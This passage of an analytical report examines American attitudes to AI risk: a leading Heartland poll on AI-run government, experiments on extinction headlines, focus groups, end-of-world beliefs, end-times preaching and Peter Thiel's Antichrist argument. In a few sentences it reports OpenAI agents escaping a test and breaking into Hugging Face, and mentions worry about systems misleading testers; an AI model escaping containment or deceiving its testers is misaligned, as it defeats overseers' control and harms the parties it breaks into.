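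Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland centre that ran the poll, saw an "AI strong man mentality". He believes young people think their institutions are so broken that AI could hardly do worse.

The survey did not ask about trust in institutions, but Rasmussen gave respondents Kendal's explanation before they answered. According to the full wording in Rasmussen Reports' tables, respondents were first told that some people suggest a more influential role for AI and that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of government. They were then asked about replacing lawmakers, on the condition that AI continues to improve. In an earlier poll that the two organisations ran in May 2025, respondents read that AI "raises serious concerns" just before they were asked to support a law about it, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025).

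Nobody asked a comparison group the question without its preamble, so the size of the preamble's effect is unknown. However, the military question still drew 35% support with a preamble that mentions wars and the aim of reducing deaths but not failing institutions. This hints that many of these respondents may be willing to hand things over to AI for whatever reason the pollster offers.

If disillusionment were the cause, support should be highest among the most disillusioned. The tables allow a rough check, because the same survey asked whether people expected their economic future and personal happiness to be better than their parents'. In the table below, support includes everyone who strongly or somewhat supported AI control of policy.

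| Voters aged 18 to 39 | Support AI control of policy | Expect to do better than their parents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 24% |
| Strongly approve of Trump | 57% | 44% |
| Strongly disapprove of Trump | 24% | 13% |
| Religion very important | 54% | 42% |
| Religion not at all important | 22% | 9% |
| Urban | 48% | 31% |
| Rural | 33% | 17% |

The groups most supportive of rule by AI were also the most hopeful about their own lives. This counts against Kendal's reading but doesn't refute it, since some of Trump's strongest supporters like him because they think the rest of the government is corrupt. Taken at face value, the table also shows that devout young voters are far more open to an AI government than secular ones, and that rural voters are less open to it than urban ones.

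This result may not reflect what respondents believe. "Strongly support", "strongly approve", "very important" and "better" each come first in the answer lists Rasmussen published, so someone who always clicked the first answer would be counted as a religious, optimistic Trump supporter who wants to be governed by AI.

Such people are common in opt-in polls, which are online polls whose participants sign themselves up, often for a reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a study for Pew Research Center, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 respondents questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of four such questions. False answers were especially common among people who claimed to be under 30 or Hispanic. In an earlier Pew test, 12% of under-30s in an opt-in sample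 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. In the Heartland poll, 59% of Hispanic respondents supported AI control of policy, compared with 33% of white respondents.

Rasmussen's report does not explain how the firm recruited its online respondents, so outsiders cannot tell how badly careless answers affected the poll. If, for example, 18% of the sample answered carelessly and all of them ended up supporting AI control, support among everyone else would be 28%. That would still be remarkably high, but it would be lower than four in ten, and the differences between groups in the table could largely disappear.

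Heartland also had an interest in an alarming result, because it campaigns against state power and could use a finding that young people would surrender their liberty to a computer. It ran the survey with StoppingSocialism.com, and The Washington Times (2025) identifies Kendal as director of the institute's Socialism Research Center. The same survey asked young voters whether they wanted a democratic socialist as president. To its credit, the partnership published the wording and the breakdowns, so anyone can check them, though few readers will have done so. The Washington Times quoted the question without its preamble, and *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds*, on the website of the Christian radio station 98.3 FM The Word, repeated the figure and also left out the preamble.

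### Extinction headlines

Surveys like these can't show how a warning affects the people who hear it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that did measure this. They tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as many critics of the AI risk argument maintain. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

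Participants were randomly assigned to read nothing or to read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. All of them then rated what AI might do.

The extinction headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of comparisons made.

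Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered ratings of the harms' importance by 0.42 points out of ten. That drop was borderline statistically significant, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they read.

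This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction charge. It is weaker evidence about attention, because survey respondents can rate every danger on the list highly, while legislators and newspaper editors have to choose which to focus on. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of coverage.

The experiments do not show how distrustful audiences respond to the headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite every headline in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent. They did not vary the source, and they report no measure of trust. They balanced the samples for ideology, so conservatives took part, but conservatives who sign up to answer academics' questions are not necessarily distrustful.

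An average can also hide people who reacted against the message. If a quarter of the participants had become less convinced by 0.3 points while the rest became more convinced by 0.45, the average rise would still be about 0.26, close to what the researchers found. The article gives no breakdown that would rule this out. Its list of 19 outcomes includes "conspiracies" and belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI, but the published results cover neither. The data are in a public archive, so someone could check whether extinction warnings make people more conspiratorial.

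### Who gives the warning

Chu and colleagues tested the messenger effect for the Covid vaccines, but published experiments of this kind on AI catastrophe are hard to find. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, from the Institute for Family Studies, compared reactions to statements by Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley and Marc Andreessen, but without naming the speakers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at a Harvard talk that the university's science division and library helped to host, so the audience probably included few people who distrust scientists.

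The most suggestive evidence comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and in August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen to it. The first script gave warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

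For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and that the warnings about future dangers no longer came across as fearmongering.

This fits the idea that distrust leads people to discount testimony more than evidence of something that has happened. Wade can dismiss Altman's opinion as marketing, but a break-in that embarrassed Altman's company is harder to dismiss that way. The comparison is not an experiment, though. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an open admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood. The participants also accepted the story on the word of whoever read it to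 them. Someone who thinks AI companies stage such incidents as advertising might have reacted differently.

A concrete example may also explain why these groups warmed to a subject that had previously tested badly. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the lack of anything in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. They did this work in 2025, before the break-in gave campaigners a case to describe.

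Conservatives in the Engagious groups supported limits on AI even if they did not accept the catastrophic argument. In the first round, participants were unmoved by executives' warnings but backed all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but would grudgingly accept specific rules. Some liberals also had doubts, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators.

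Another experiment may soon show how much political identity shapes these reactions. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a randomised trial registered to run from August to November 2026, prompts participants to think about their economic or other identities and then has them divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. It has no published results yet. Its policy questions cover inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, so even a clear result would not show whom distrustful people would believe about losing control of AI.

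## How belief in the end of the world affects responses to risk

Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction was a weak campaign theme, partly, they thought, because people have nothing in their own lives to compare an AI takeover with. But many Americans already expect the world to end, which gives them a comparison. They will interpret a warning about AI through their beliefs about who will end the world and what will come afterwards.

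In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) found that Americans who expected the world to end soon were more willing to support drastic action against global dangers. Support was lower among those who believed that God or another supernatural force would cause the end.

### Who thinks the end is near

Pew Research Center (2022) has the best figures on how common the belief is. It surveyed 10,156 adults that April, seven months before ChatGPT came out, and found that 39% believed "we are living in the end times" and 58% did not. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so bogus respondents are much less of a problem than in opt-in polls.

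| Group | Believe we are living in the end times | Expect Jesus to return in their lifetime (definitely or probably) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 39% | 10% |
| Historically Black Protestant churches | 76% | 22% |
| Evangelical Protestants | 63% | 21% |
| Catholics | 27% | 7% |

Most people who think the end times have begun apparently do not count on living to see them finish. Half of evangelicals were unsure whether Jesus would return in their lifetime, and another 21% thought he would not. Among Americans with no religion, 23% also agreed that the end times have begun, so some respondents may mean little more than that the world is in a bad state.

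Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe we are living in the end times, but the belief was most common in churches like Loretta's, whose members mostly vote Democratic. A campaigner who pictures the typical believer as a white Republican will overlook these churchgoers.

Belief in the end times also does not seem to make people more partisan, even though expecting a final struggle between good and evil might lead them to see the other party as evil. Religion in Public's *The Political Implications of End Times Belief* (2020) compared how warmly people felt towards each party. End-times belief made little difference among Republicans and independents, and Democrats who held it were less polarised than other Democrats. This is mildly good news for anyone who wants a coalition across party lines, although the analysis predates the politics of AI.

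Beliefs about what happens before the end may matter more for how people respond to AI risk. Pew found that 20% of Americans expect Jesus to return after conditions on Earth reach a low point, a view theologians call premillennialism. Another 3% expect him after a time of peace and prosperity, and a third think nobody can know. Among evangelicals, 44% are premillennialists and 45% think nobody can know. To a premillennialist, a worsening crisis can be a sign that prophecy is being fulfilled, and some preachers now interpret AI this way.

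### Five beliefs about the end

Earlier researchers mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet and colleagues suspected that this lumped together people with little in common. In six pilot studies with 2,079 students and members of the public in Canada and the United States, they developed a 25-item questionnaire that gives each person five separate scores:

- closeness, or how soon the end will come
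- human cause, or how far human actions will bring it about
- divine cause, or how far God or another supernatural force will
- personal control, or how much influence the respondent feels over it
- emotional valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad

These scores are distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

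The main survey followed in mid-2025, with 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. The researchers made their hypotheses and analysis plan public before collecting the data. They randomly assigned each participant one of the World Economic Forum's five categories of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it was tolerable, then said whether they would support three extreme actions against it: spending 10% of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order" (quoted from the paper in Felton (2026), *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*).

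Felton reports that 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, which many headlines rounded up to a third. The figure is only a rough guide to the country as a whole, because the researchers sought a religiously varied sample and Muslims and Jews are a small part of the population.

The six groups differed most on whether the end of the world will have a divine cause. Among the Christian groups, evangelicals believed most strongly that the end will have a divine cause, that it is near and that it will be good. Muslims had the highest average scores on all five beliefs, though the debate mostly concerns evangelicals. The non-religious scored lowest on closeness and divine cause but about the same as the other groups on human cause. Belief in the end generally declined with age, but it held steady among evangelicals and seemed to rise among Muslims.

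Politics and socioeconomic status each explained less than 6% of the variation in these beliefs. Ethnicity explained less than 2%, which is surprising given Pew's finding that 68% of Black Americans and 34% of white Americans believe we are living in the end times. But the two studies asked different questions, and "end times" is a phrase people learn in church. A small group can also differ sharply from everyone else without explaining much of the variation in a whole sample.

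### How the beliefs relate to risk

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end was close saw the risk they were assigned as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action. People who believed humans would cause the end also perceived higher risk, and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that they were more supportive of extreme action. People who believed in a divine cause were less supportive of it. People who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic government interventions.

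End-of-world beliefs explained about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate, which is a lot for a study of attitudes. In research by Stein and colleagues, conspiracy mentality explained 4% of the variation in attitudes to AI, though that was a single trait and the end-of-world figures are for a set of five beliefs.

The 15% measures how well end-of-world beliefs predict views of risk, while the figure of less than 6% for political conservatism measures how well politics predicts end-of-world beliefs. StudyFinds compares the two as if end-of-world belief mattered more than twice as much as politics.

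Part of the 15% may also follow almost by definition. Someone who believes that people will destroy the world with their weapons or machines already considers some human-made danger extremely severe, so a high rating for nuclear war partly repeats that belief. The result for divine cause is more informative, because believing that God will end the world does not require anyone to oppose spending money on pandemics.

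Conspiracy mentality does not seem to explain these patterns. The five beliefs still predicted people's responses when Billet and colleagues controlled for conspiratorial thinking, religious fundamentalism, neuroticism and conservatism. Controlling for fundamentalism is a demanding test, since fundamentalists are presumably the most likely to think that God will end the world.

### Two sisters

Ada and Ruth are sisters who belong to the same Pentecostal church. Both expect the world to end within thirty years, both think something better will follow, and neither thinks she can do much about it. They differ only on the cause. Ada believes God has set the date and will end the world whatever people do, while Ruth believes people will end it through recklessness.

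Suppose both sisters take the survey and get the questions on technology. They expect the end soon, so both are likely to rate the danger as more severe than a neighbour who expects the world to carry on. Ruth will probably give the higher rating, because she expects people to cause the end and AI is one way they might do it. The sisters are also likely to disagree about what to do. Ruth might think it worth paying a tenth of American GDP, roughly $3 trillion a year, while Ada might think it pointless, or even presumptuous, to spend any sum on moving a date that God has fixed.

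A pollster who asked only whether the world will end in their lifetime would record the same answer from both.

Their pastor's view of extreme action is harder to predict. He thinks that God will use human recklessness as his instrument, so he scores high on both divine and human causes, which push his view in opposite directions. His position is probably common. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet reports general agreement, as much among religious people as among others, that humans "play an important role in the fate of our species".

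Churches also differ over how much a divine plan leaves to human effort. In Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, the medieval historian Matthew Gabriele suggests that Calvinists, who believe in predestination, may think nothing can be done about the end. He finds more belief in human agency in the Catholic and Orthodox traditions. Medieval Christians who supported a holy king or a movement for moral reform could hope to delay the end, though not prevent it. If Gabriele is right, a Catholic and a Calvinist who both believe God will cause the end of the world might respond differently to a proposed limit on AI.

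Ada would not necessarily oppose such a limit. Billet and colleagues asked about martial law and revolution, and many people who would reject both would still want the government to test an AI system before a company sells it. The conservatives in the Engagious groups backed testing whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Ada might back it too, for her grandchildren's sake, as long as nobody described it to her as a way to prevent the end of the world.

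### People who look forward to the end

Participants who thought the end would ultimately be good were more tolerant of risk. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet says that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and expect to help bring it about, can bear threats that distress others. Similarly, *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting* (Levesque, 2016) describes five studies that linked acceptance of the world's end to belief in literal immortality.

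The same participants were also more supportive of extreme action, which is much harder to explain, because people who welcome the apocalypse would seem to have little reason to support martial law to prevent a disaster. The researchers wondered whether these participants were extremists who like drastic measures of any kind, but the result held after accounting for fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. The researchers call it puzzling, and Gabriele told Nautilus that he would want to understand it further.

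One possible explanation is that one of the extreme actions, overthrowing the government and social order, also describes what some people hope the end of the world will be. Billet told DW that some people use the phrase to mean a transformation of civilisation that may lead to utopia. They could support a revolution for its own sake, rather than mainly to reduce the risk. If this is right, the puzzle should shrink when researchers look only at support for spending 10% of GDP, because that spending is not part of the transformation these people hope for.

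The three actions would also divide people who distrust the government. Wade would be appalled by martial law and resent the spending, but he might sometimes be tempted by the overthrow.

### How far the findings reach AI

In several interviews, Billet mentions AI as one of the dangers that people who expect the end take more seriously. The evidence about AI is weaker than this suggests, because each participant rated only one of five categories of risk, and only about 280 people rated technological risks. If the six religious groups were equal in size, fewer than 50 of those people were evangelicals. With 280 people, a true correlation of 0.15 could easily be measured as anything from 0.03 to 0.27. Even if the pattern is clear across all five categories, it could be weak or missing for technology, and nobody could tell from a sample this small.

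The technological category covered more than AI. DW gives artificial intelligence and disinformation as examples, so a participant worried about faked videos of politicians could give the category the highest rating without thinking about superintelligence. Asking several hundred people of each faith about losing control of AI, alongside the same 25 items, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

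A religious end of the world also differs from the catastrophe in the AI risk argument. According to *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026), almost everyone thought humanity was indestructible for nearly all of Western history. Many Christians still have a reason to think so, because they expect people to be alive when Jesus returns. Ada could accept that companies will lose control of AI and that millions will die, and still be certain that no machine can kill everyone. Campaigners who focus on extinction are asking her to give up a point of doctrine, even though most of the policies they want do not depend on extinction being possible.

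Climate change is the obvious precedent, because it is also a human-made danger that some people describe in apocalyptic terms. Pew asked its 2022 questions partly to see whether end-times belief was a factor in Americans' views on the environment. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the wider evidence on such beliefs and climate attitudes as mixed. It cites a study of mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse more as a chance of renewal than as outright destruction. Someone who knew only that these students expected an apocalypse could infer little about their views on climate policy.

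The survey is also correlational, so the beliefs may not cause the responses to risk. Alarming news about technology could instead be persuading people that the end is close and that humans will cause it. If so, AI safety organisations may be helping to create the end-of-world beliefs they encounter.

A general unease could also produce both. Michael Mills of the University of Kent, who studies preppers, people who stockpile for disaster, told Walker (2026), in *The internet's latest obsession*, that modern doomsday fear is mostly "an overall reaction to uncertainty" and seldom about one scenario. Preppers have historically leaned right, and Mills adds that their fears rose under Presidents Obama and Biden and eased for some after Trump won in 2016. Billet and colleagues ran their main survey during Trump's second term, so their respondents on the right may have been unusually calm. The survey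 also predates the warnings of September 2026 and the wave of doomsday talk that Walker found online that November, in which AI was one of many fears, along with war and the cost of living.

Believers who want something done about a risk may still do little themselves. A study described on the University of Michigan's CPS Blog (Center for Political Studies) found that Americans with an "apocalyptic mindset", meaning extremely negative beliefs about society's future, were less motivated to vote and less active in politics generally. The mindset predicted political activity about as strongly as income did, but in the opposite direction. This may not contradict the results on how close people think the end is, since expecting the end soon is different from despairing of society. But going to a county meeting takes more time than approving of drastic action in an online survey, and it requires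 some hope that the meeting will matter.

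## AI in end-times preaching and the charge of serving the Antichrist

People who expect the world to end soon mostly learn what to watch for from preachers, authors and broadcasters, some of whom now talk about AI. These speakers and writers share the sense of danger of researchers who warn about AI risk, but they usually describe a different disaster. Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, cites some of the same Bible passages to argue that people who want to halt AI for safety reasons are helping the Antichrist.

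### An idol, the mark of the beast, or a sign

Some Christian writers call AI an idol, something people make and then worship. They can hold this view without believing the end is near. An essay in Christianity Today compares hopes for artificial general intelligence to the golden calf, the statue the Israelites made when they grew tired of waiting for Moses. The essayist thinks uncertainty makes people turn to gods they can see. Good Faith Media's *gods of the Gaps* is harsher, accusing technological utopians of being willing to sacrifice vulnerable people to a god they have yet to build. In The Washington Informer, a minister warns that technology could one day write its own Bible and try to take God's place.

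The AI risk argument is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as an idol, because idols in the Bible are powerless. The golden calf does nothing, and the Israelites suffer for worshipping it. Felix Njeh, an engineer interviewed in the Informer, similarly says that AI has processing power but no breath of life. A churchgoer who agrees has a good reason not to pray to a chatbot, but no particular reason to expect one to escape its makers' control. A chatbot could do that without a soul if it had the ability and a misplaced goal.

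The mark of the beast comes from Revelation 13, where a ruler forbids anyone to buy or sell without it. For most of history, nobody could have enforced such a rule worldwide. AI makes it easier to imagine, since software could check every payment and recognise every face. *Oxford Scholar Warns of AI’s Spiritual and Societal Risks*, from the American prophecy broadcaster Endtime Ministries, relays the worries of John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and defender of Christianity, about manipulation, surveillance and totalitarian control. Many secular critics share these worries.

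Other teachers treat news about AI as a sign that prophecy is coming true. Olive Tree Ministries' *AI & The Antichrist* (2025) cites a Heartland Institute poll in which 41% of young voters said they would let AI run government policy. The poll used a leading preamble, but the ministry lists the result under "Prophecy Watch" as evidence that the world is ready for the Antichrist. In CBN News' *Tech Chaos and the End Times* (2026), the combat veteran Ben Peterson responds to a run of technology outages by warning against dependence on AI. The Christian Post's *Brandon Biggs warns against 'AI metamorphosis'* (2026) introduces a YouTuber who says he foresaw the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and is now alarmed about superintelligence.

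These examples do not show how common such teaching is, because ministries that specialise in prophecy publish a great deal and pastors who never mention AI leave nothing on the subject for researchers to find.

### From a machine nobody controls to a man who controls everyone

Bryan Smith gives a fuller version in Endtime Ministries' *The Race to Build a God?*. He starts from remarks by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had criticised competitors for acting as though they were "creating God" by building a single, tightly controlled superintelligence. Smith writes that the Bible never predicts computer algorithms and that neither AI nor Zuckerberg's comments fulfil any prophecy.

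He sees a biblical pattern that would repeat if a handful of institutions controlled the most powerful AI. Lucifer wanted to be like God. The builders of the Tower of Babel, united by one language, tried to build a civilisation without God, who scattered them. The books of Daniel and Revelation describe a last empire in which ten rulers pool their authority under the Antichrist.

The danger and the deception both remain in this retelling, but AI researchers worry that a system will mislead the people testing it, whereas prophecy teachers worry that a ruler will mislead humanity. Loss of control is missing. In Smith's account, catastrophe comes when somebody uses the machine to control everything, rather than when nobody can control the machine. The technical cause is missing too, since it makes no difference to Smith whether developers can fix a system's goals. He is concerned with the ambitions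 of Satan and of proud human beings.

This matters most for proposed remedies. Smith describes one side of the debate as wanting a relatively small group of organisations to oversee powerful systems and keep them safe. Many AI safety researchers would consider that fairly modest, but to Smith it resembles Babel. His position is therefore close to that of Zuckerberg, who wants AI spread widely and whose company makes it, although Smith says agreeing with Zuckerberg is almost beside the point. A treaty on superintelligence might look even worse to his audience, because rival nations would have to pool their authority. An ordinary American law requiring companies to test their systems would raise this difficulty less sharply, if at all.

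Prophecy teaching about AI need not be a conspiracy narrative. Smith predicts a future empire but does not accuse anyone of secretly planning it. A preacher would only have to name the ten rulers, though, to turn this prediction into a conspiracy narrative.

Frightening AI forecasts can also add more to a preacher's credibility than to the forecaster's. In The Wall Street Journal's October 2026 report on AI in the pulpit, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina said that gloomy forecasts persuade people that the preacher was right. Campaigners hope for the opposite effect, that a trusted pastor will make a scientist more believable. If the pastor is correct, company heads who talk about extinction are making his account of the end times more believable, including the parts they would reject. This is one man's impression, and he is hardly neutral, but it is plausible that someone who has heard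 for thirty years that time is running out would be impressed to hear it from people who build computers.

Preachers differ on what to do about AI. Peterson wants people to depend on it less, which a family can do without waiting for Congress. In *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (The Christian Post, 2026), Joseph Mattera mostly offers reassurance, arguing that history ends with Christ rather than with machines ruling over ruins. He accepts that people could cause enormous devastation, as nuclear weapons show, but denies that they could wipe out humanity, because Jesus promised in Matthew 24 that God would cut the worst days short.

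A reader could take this as a reason not to worry, which would fit the finding by Billet and colleagues that people who expect God to end the world are less supportive of drastic action. However, Mattera also writes that no company, government or scientist has the moral authority to decide whether the human race continues, because that belongs to God. A campaigner could use this argument against any company that gambles with human extinction, even though Mattera is sure that no company could actually wipe out humanity.

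### Pastors who reject the end-times reading

*NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (The Christian Post, 2026) reports a question from a woman in Washington, D.C., to N. T. Wright, a New Testament scholar and former Anglican bishop of Durham who answers listeners on a podcast. She fears that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, a fear close to the AI risk argument itself. She compares AI to Babel and asks whether she has misunderstood the Bible's promises or whether her faith is too weak.

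Wright compared the danger with the fear of nuclear war in the 1950s, and recalled that the great powers had agreed to prevent such a war. He did not tell her that the danger was imaginary. When his co-host asked whether the Antichrist could be an algorithm, he called this "a very American question". He linked the question to dispensationalism, which he said is almost absent from Britain. Dispensationalism is a way of reading scripture that divides history into stages and lays out the events of the last one.

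Wright wants Christians to pray for wise leaders and a wise use of technology, and to refuse to let AI take over the responsibility for the world that God gave to people. That last concern resembles the worry about passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues mention. Wright also believes that God limits the damage sinful people can do, but the Cold War agreements he cites also required diplomats to negotiate them.

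Andy Brown, the senior pastor of First Baptist Church in Starkville, Mississippi, has a much calmer view. In Bulldog News' *The Automatic Faith Project* (2025), he says that AI is presented as autonomous but is "just a model", and that the user controls what goes in, so a conversation with AI is often a conversation with yourself. His church has used it to summarise and transcribe sermons.

Brown's view rules out a digital Antichrist, but it also rules out the AI risk argument, since something that only reflects its user could not pursue a goal of its own. He was speaking in 2025, and his description of AI is harder to apply to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later. A pastor who dismisses prophecy about AI may not be receptive to campaigners' warnings either, because he may just think AI is useful software.

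### Thiel's argument

Thiel agrees with the prophecy teachers that the Antichrist is a serious subject, but he expects him to oppose technology rather than exploit it. He had discussed the idea in a Hoover Institution interview in October 2024, then developed it in four closed-door lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. The lectures leaked. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes the recordings at length, and Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe cover much of the same ground in First Things' *Voyages to the End of the World*. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

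1. Since the atomic bomb, people have had the means to end the world. Fears about AI, engineered diseases and the climate have followed.
2. Those who dwell on these dangers tend to want the same remedy, a global authority strong enough to stop dangerous science.
3. Nobody could escape from such an authority. Thiel sees its beginnings in tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance, which he connects with the ban on buying and selling in Revelation 13.
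4. The Bible warns of people promising "peace and safety" just before disaster (1 Thessalonians 5:3). A ruler who wanted the whole world could win it by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering protection.
5. The Antichrist of this century is therefore "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and people who campaign to stop it are his "legionnaires".

Thiel named three such people: the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He has also suggested that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian, even as an effective altruist. According to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Thiel does not think the legionnaires know whom they serve. This makes the charge different from an ordinary conspiracy theory, in which the plotters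 have a plan, and harder to rebut, because the accused cannot disprove it by showing that they are sincere.

Much of the essay in First Things is about fiction. In Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire kills millions of New Yorkers in a fake alien attack so that the Americans and Soviets will unite under a world government. In Eiichiro Oda's manga *One Piece*, a world government has ruled for eight centuries and suppressed old technology. Thiel and Wolfe prefer Oda because he shows what life under such a government would be like, whereas Moore's story ends soon after one takes power. They answer "Neither" to the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and have the Christian pray for new miracles and new technologies.

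Marc Andreessen dismisses AI risk as religious speculation, whereas Thiel accepts that technology could end the world but objects that the attempt to prevent this might be worse. He offers very little as an alternative. He declined to give his audience a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and encouraged them to think for themselves. Someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone within ten years will want to know how to prevent that, and a prayer for new technology is a strange answer because superintelligence is itself a new technology.

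### Replies to Thiel

The second step, from fear to world government, has some historical precedent. Thiel told the columnist Ross Douthat that people's usual political answer to every existential risk is "one-world governance", a remark his ally Joe Lonsdale quotes in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, which has no theological purpose, finds the same pattern from the First World War onwards. In 1932, for example, Clement Attlee, later Britain's prime minister, wanted to put civil aviation under international control because he thought bombing would otherwise wipe out civilisation. Thiel also had some basis for naming Bostrom, who has written that some inventions might be manageable only with far more surveillance and stronger global governance.

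The third step is much weaker, because countries have often limited one technology without creating a world state. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, restricted warships. Thiel and Wolfe present President Kennedy's 1963 speech on world peace as a revival of the one-world idea, but two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Yudkowsky wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which would leave most of science alone. Thiel could reply that computer chips are easier to hide than battleships, so enforcing a halt would take more intrusive inspection. That is a reasonable worry about how to design a treaty, but it doesn't depend on any claim about the Antichrist.

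Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* reports Yudkowsky's reply that, as he understood it, authorities from several denominations did not consider Thiel's views compatible with conventional Christian belief. Thiel once funded Yudkowsky, according to Gizmodo.

Some of the theologians' objections concern Thiel's use of René Girard, the French thinker to whom he traces his Christianity. Girard held that people copy one another's desires, become rivals, and restore peace by uniting against a scapegoat. Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026) explains that, for Girard, the Bible exposes this mechanism by showing that the victim, Jesus, was innocent. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* contests Thiel's use of Girard to support the *katechon*, the power that holds back the Antichrist, arguing that Girard's work undermines the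 sacred justification of force. Thiel also blames a coming world tyranny on three named individuals, which is odd for a student of Girard's theory of scapegoating.

Thiel justifies his interest in the Antichrist by saying that nobody else talks about it. The theologian Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, calls this untrue, and Endtime Ministries and Olive Tree Ministries would surely agree. Thiel may mean that nobody he meets talks about it. According to Wright, Thiel's Oxford lecture on the Antichrist attracted much less interest among British Christians than the subject does among Americans.

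Others object to Thiel's motives or to the effects of his argument. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks remarkably like the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. The resemblance is a reason for suspicion but doesn't refute the argument, and Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere. His stronger objection is that the argument closes the debate, because people can argue about whether a testing rule is well designed, but hardly with someone who thinks the rule serves the Antichrist. Churches have seen many people named as the Antichrist before. Word on Fire, a Catholic ministry, lists past candidates from Nero and Martin Luther to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and Thiel and Wolfe give a similar list themselves.

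Opposition grew when Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026. Father Paolo Benanti, who had advised Pope Francis on AI, compared the plan to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026). National Catholic Reporter recounts that the Catholic universities first linked to the event later denied any official involvement. That June, Thiel said that Pope Leo XIV's call for AI regulation made him an unwitting agent of Chinese communism, and in July he published a second essay with Wolfe. The church historian Massimo Faggioli told the newspaper that Thiel "truly believes that we are in the end times" and regards this as a time for war. Daniel Rober, who heads Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University, was more worried about Thiel's influence on Catholics such as Vice President JD Vance, whose political career Thiel helped launch.

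Rober's worry points to one way the issue could polarise. Thiel is a major Republican donor, and his argument gives religious conservatives a scriptural reason to oppose international limits on AI. No survey shows that ordinary churchgoers have adopted it, and most have probably never read First Things. But people who follow Smith's kind of teaching already expect a world government to be evil, so they could reach Thiel's conclusion about a treaty without hearing of him. They could also turn the argument against him. Douthat has suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might find Palantir's surveillance technology useful, and an Antichrist who uses surveillance is much closer than a Luddite one to what prophecy teachers normally fear.

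### Very little fieldwork in churches

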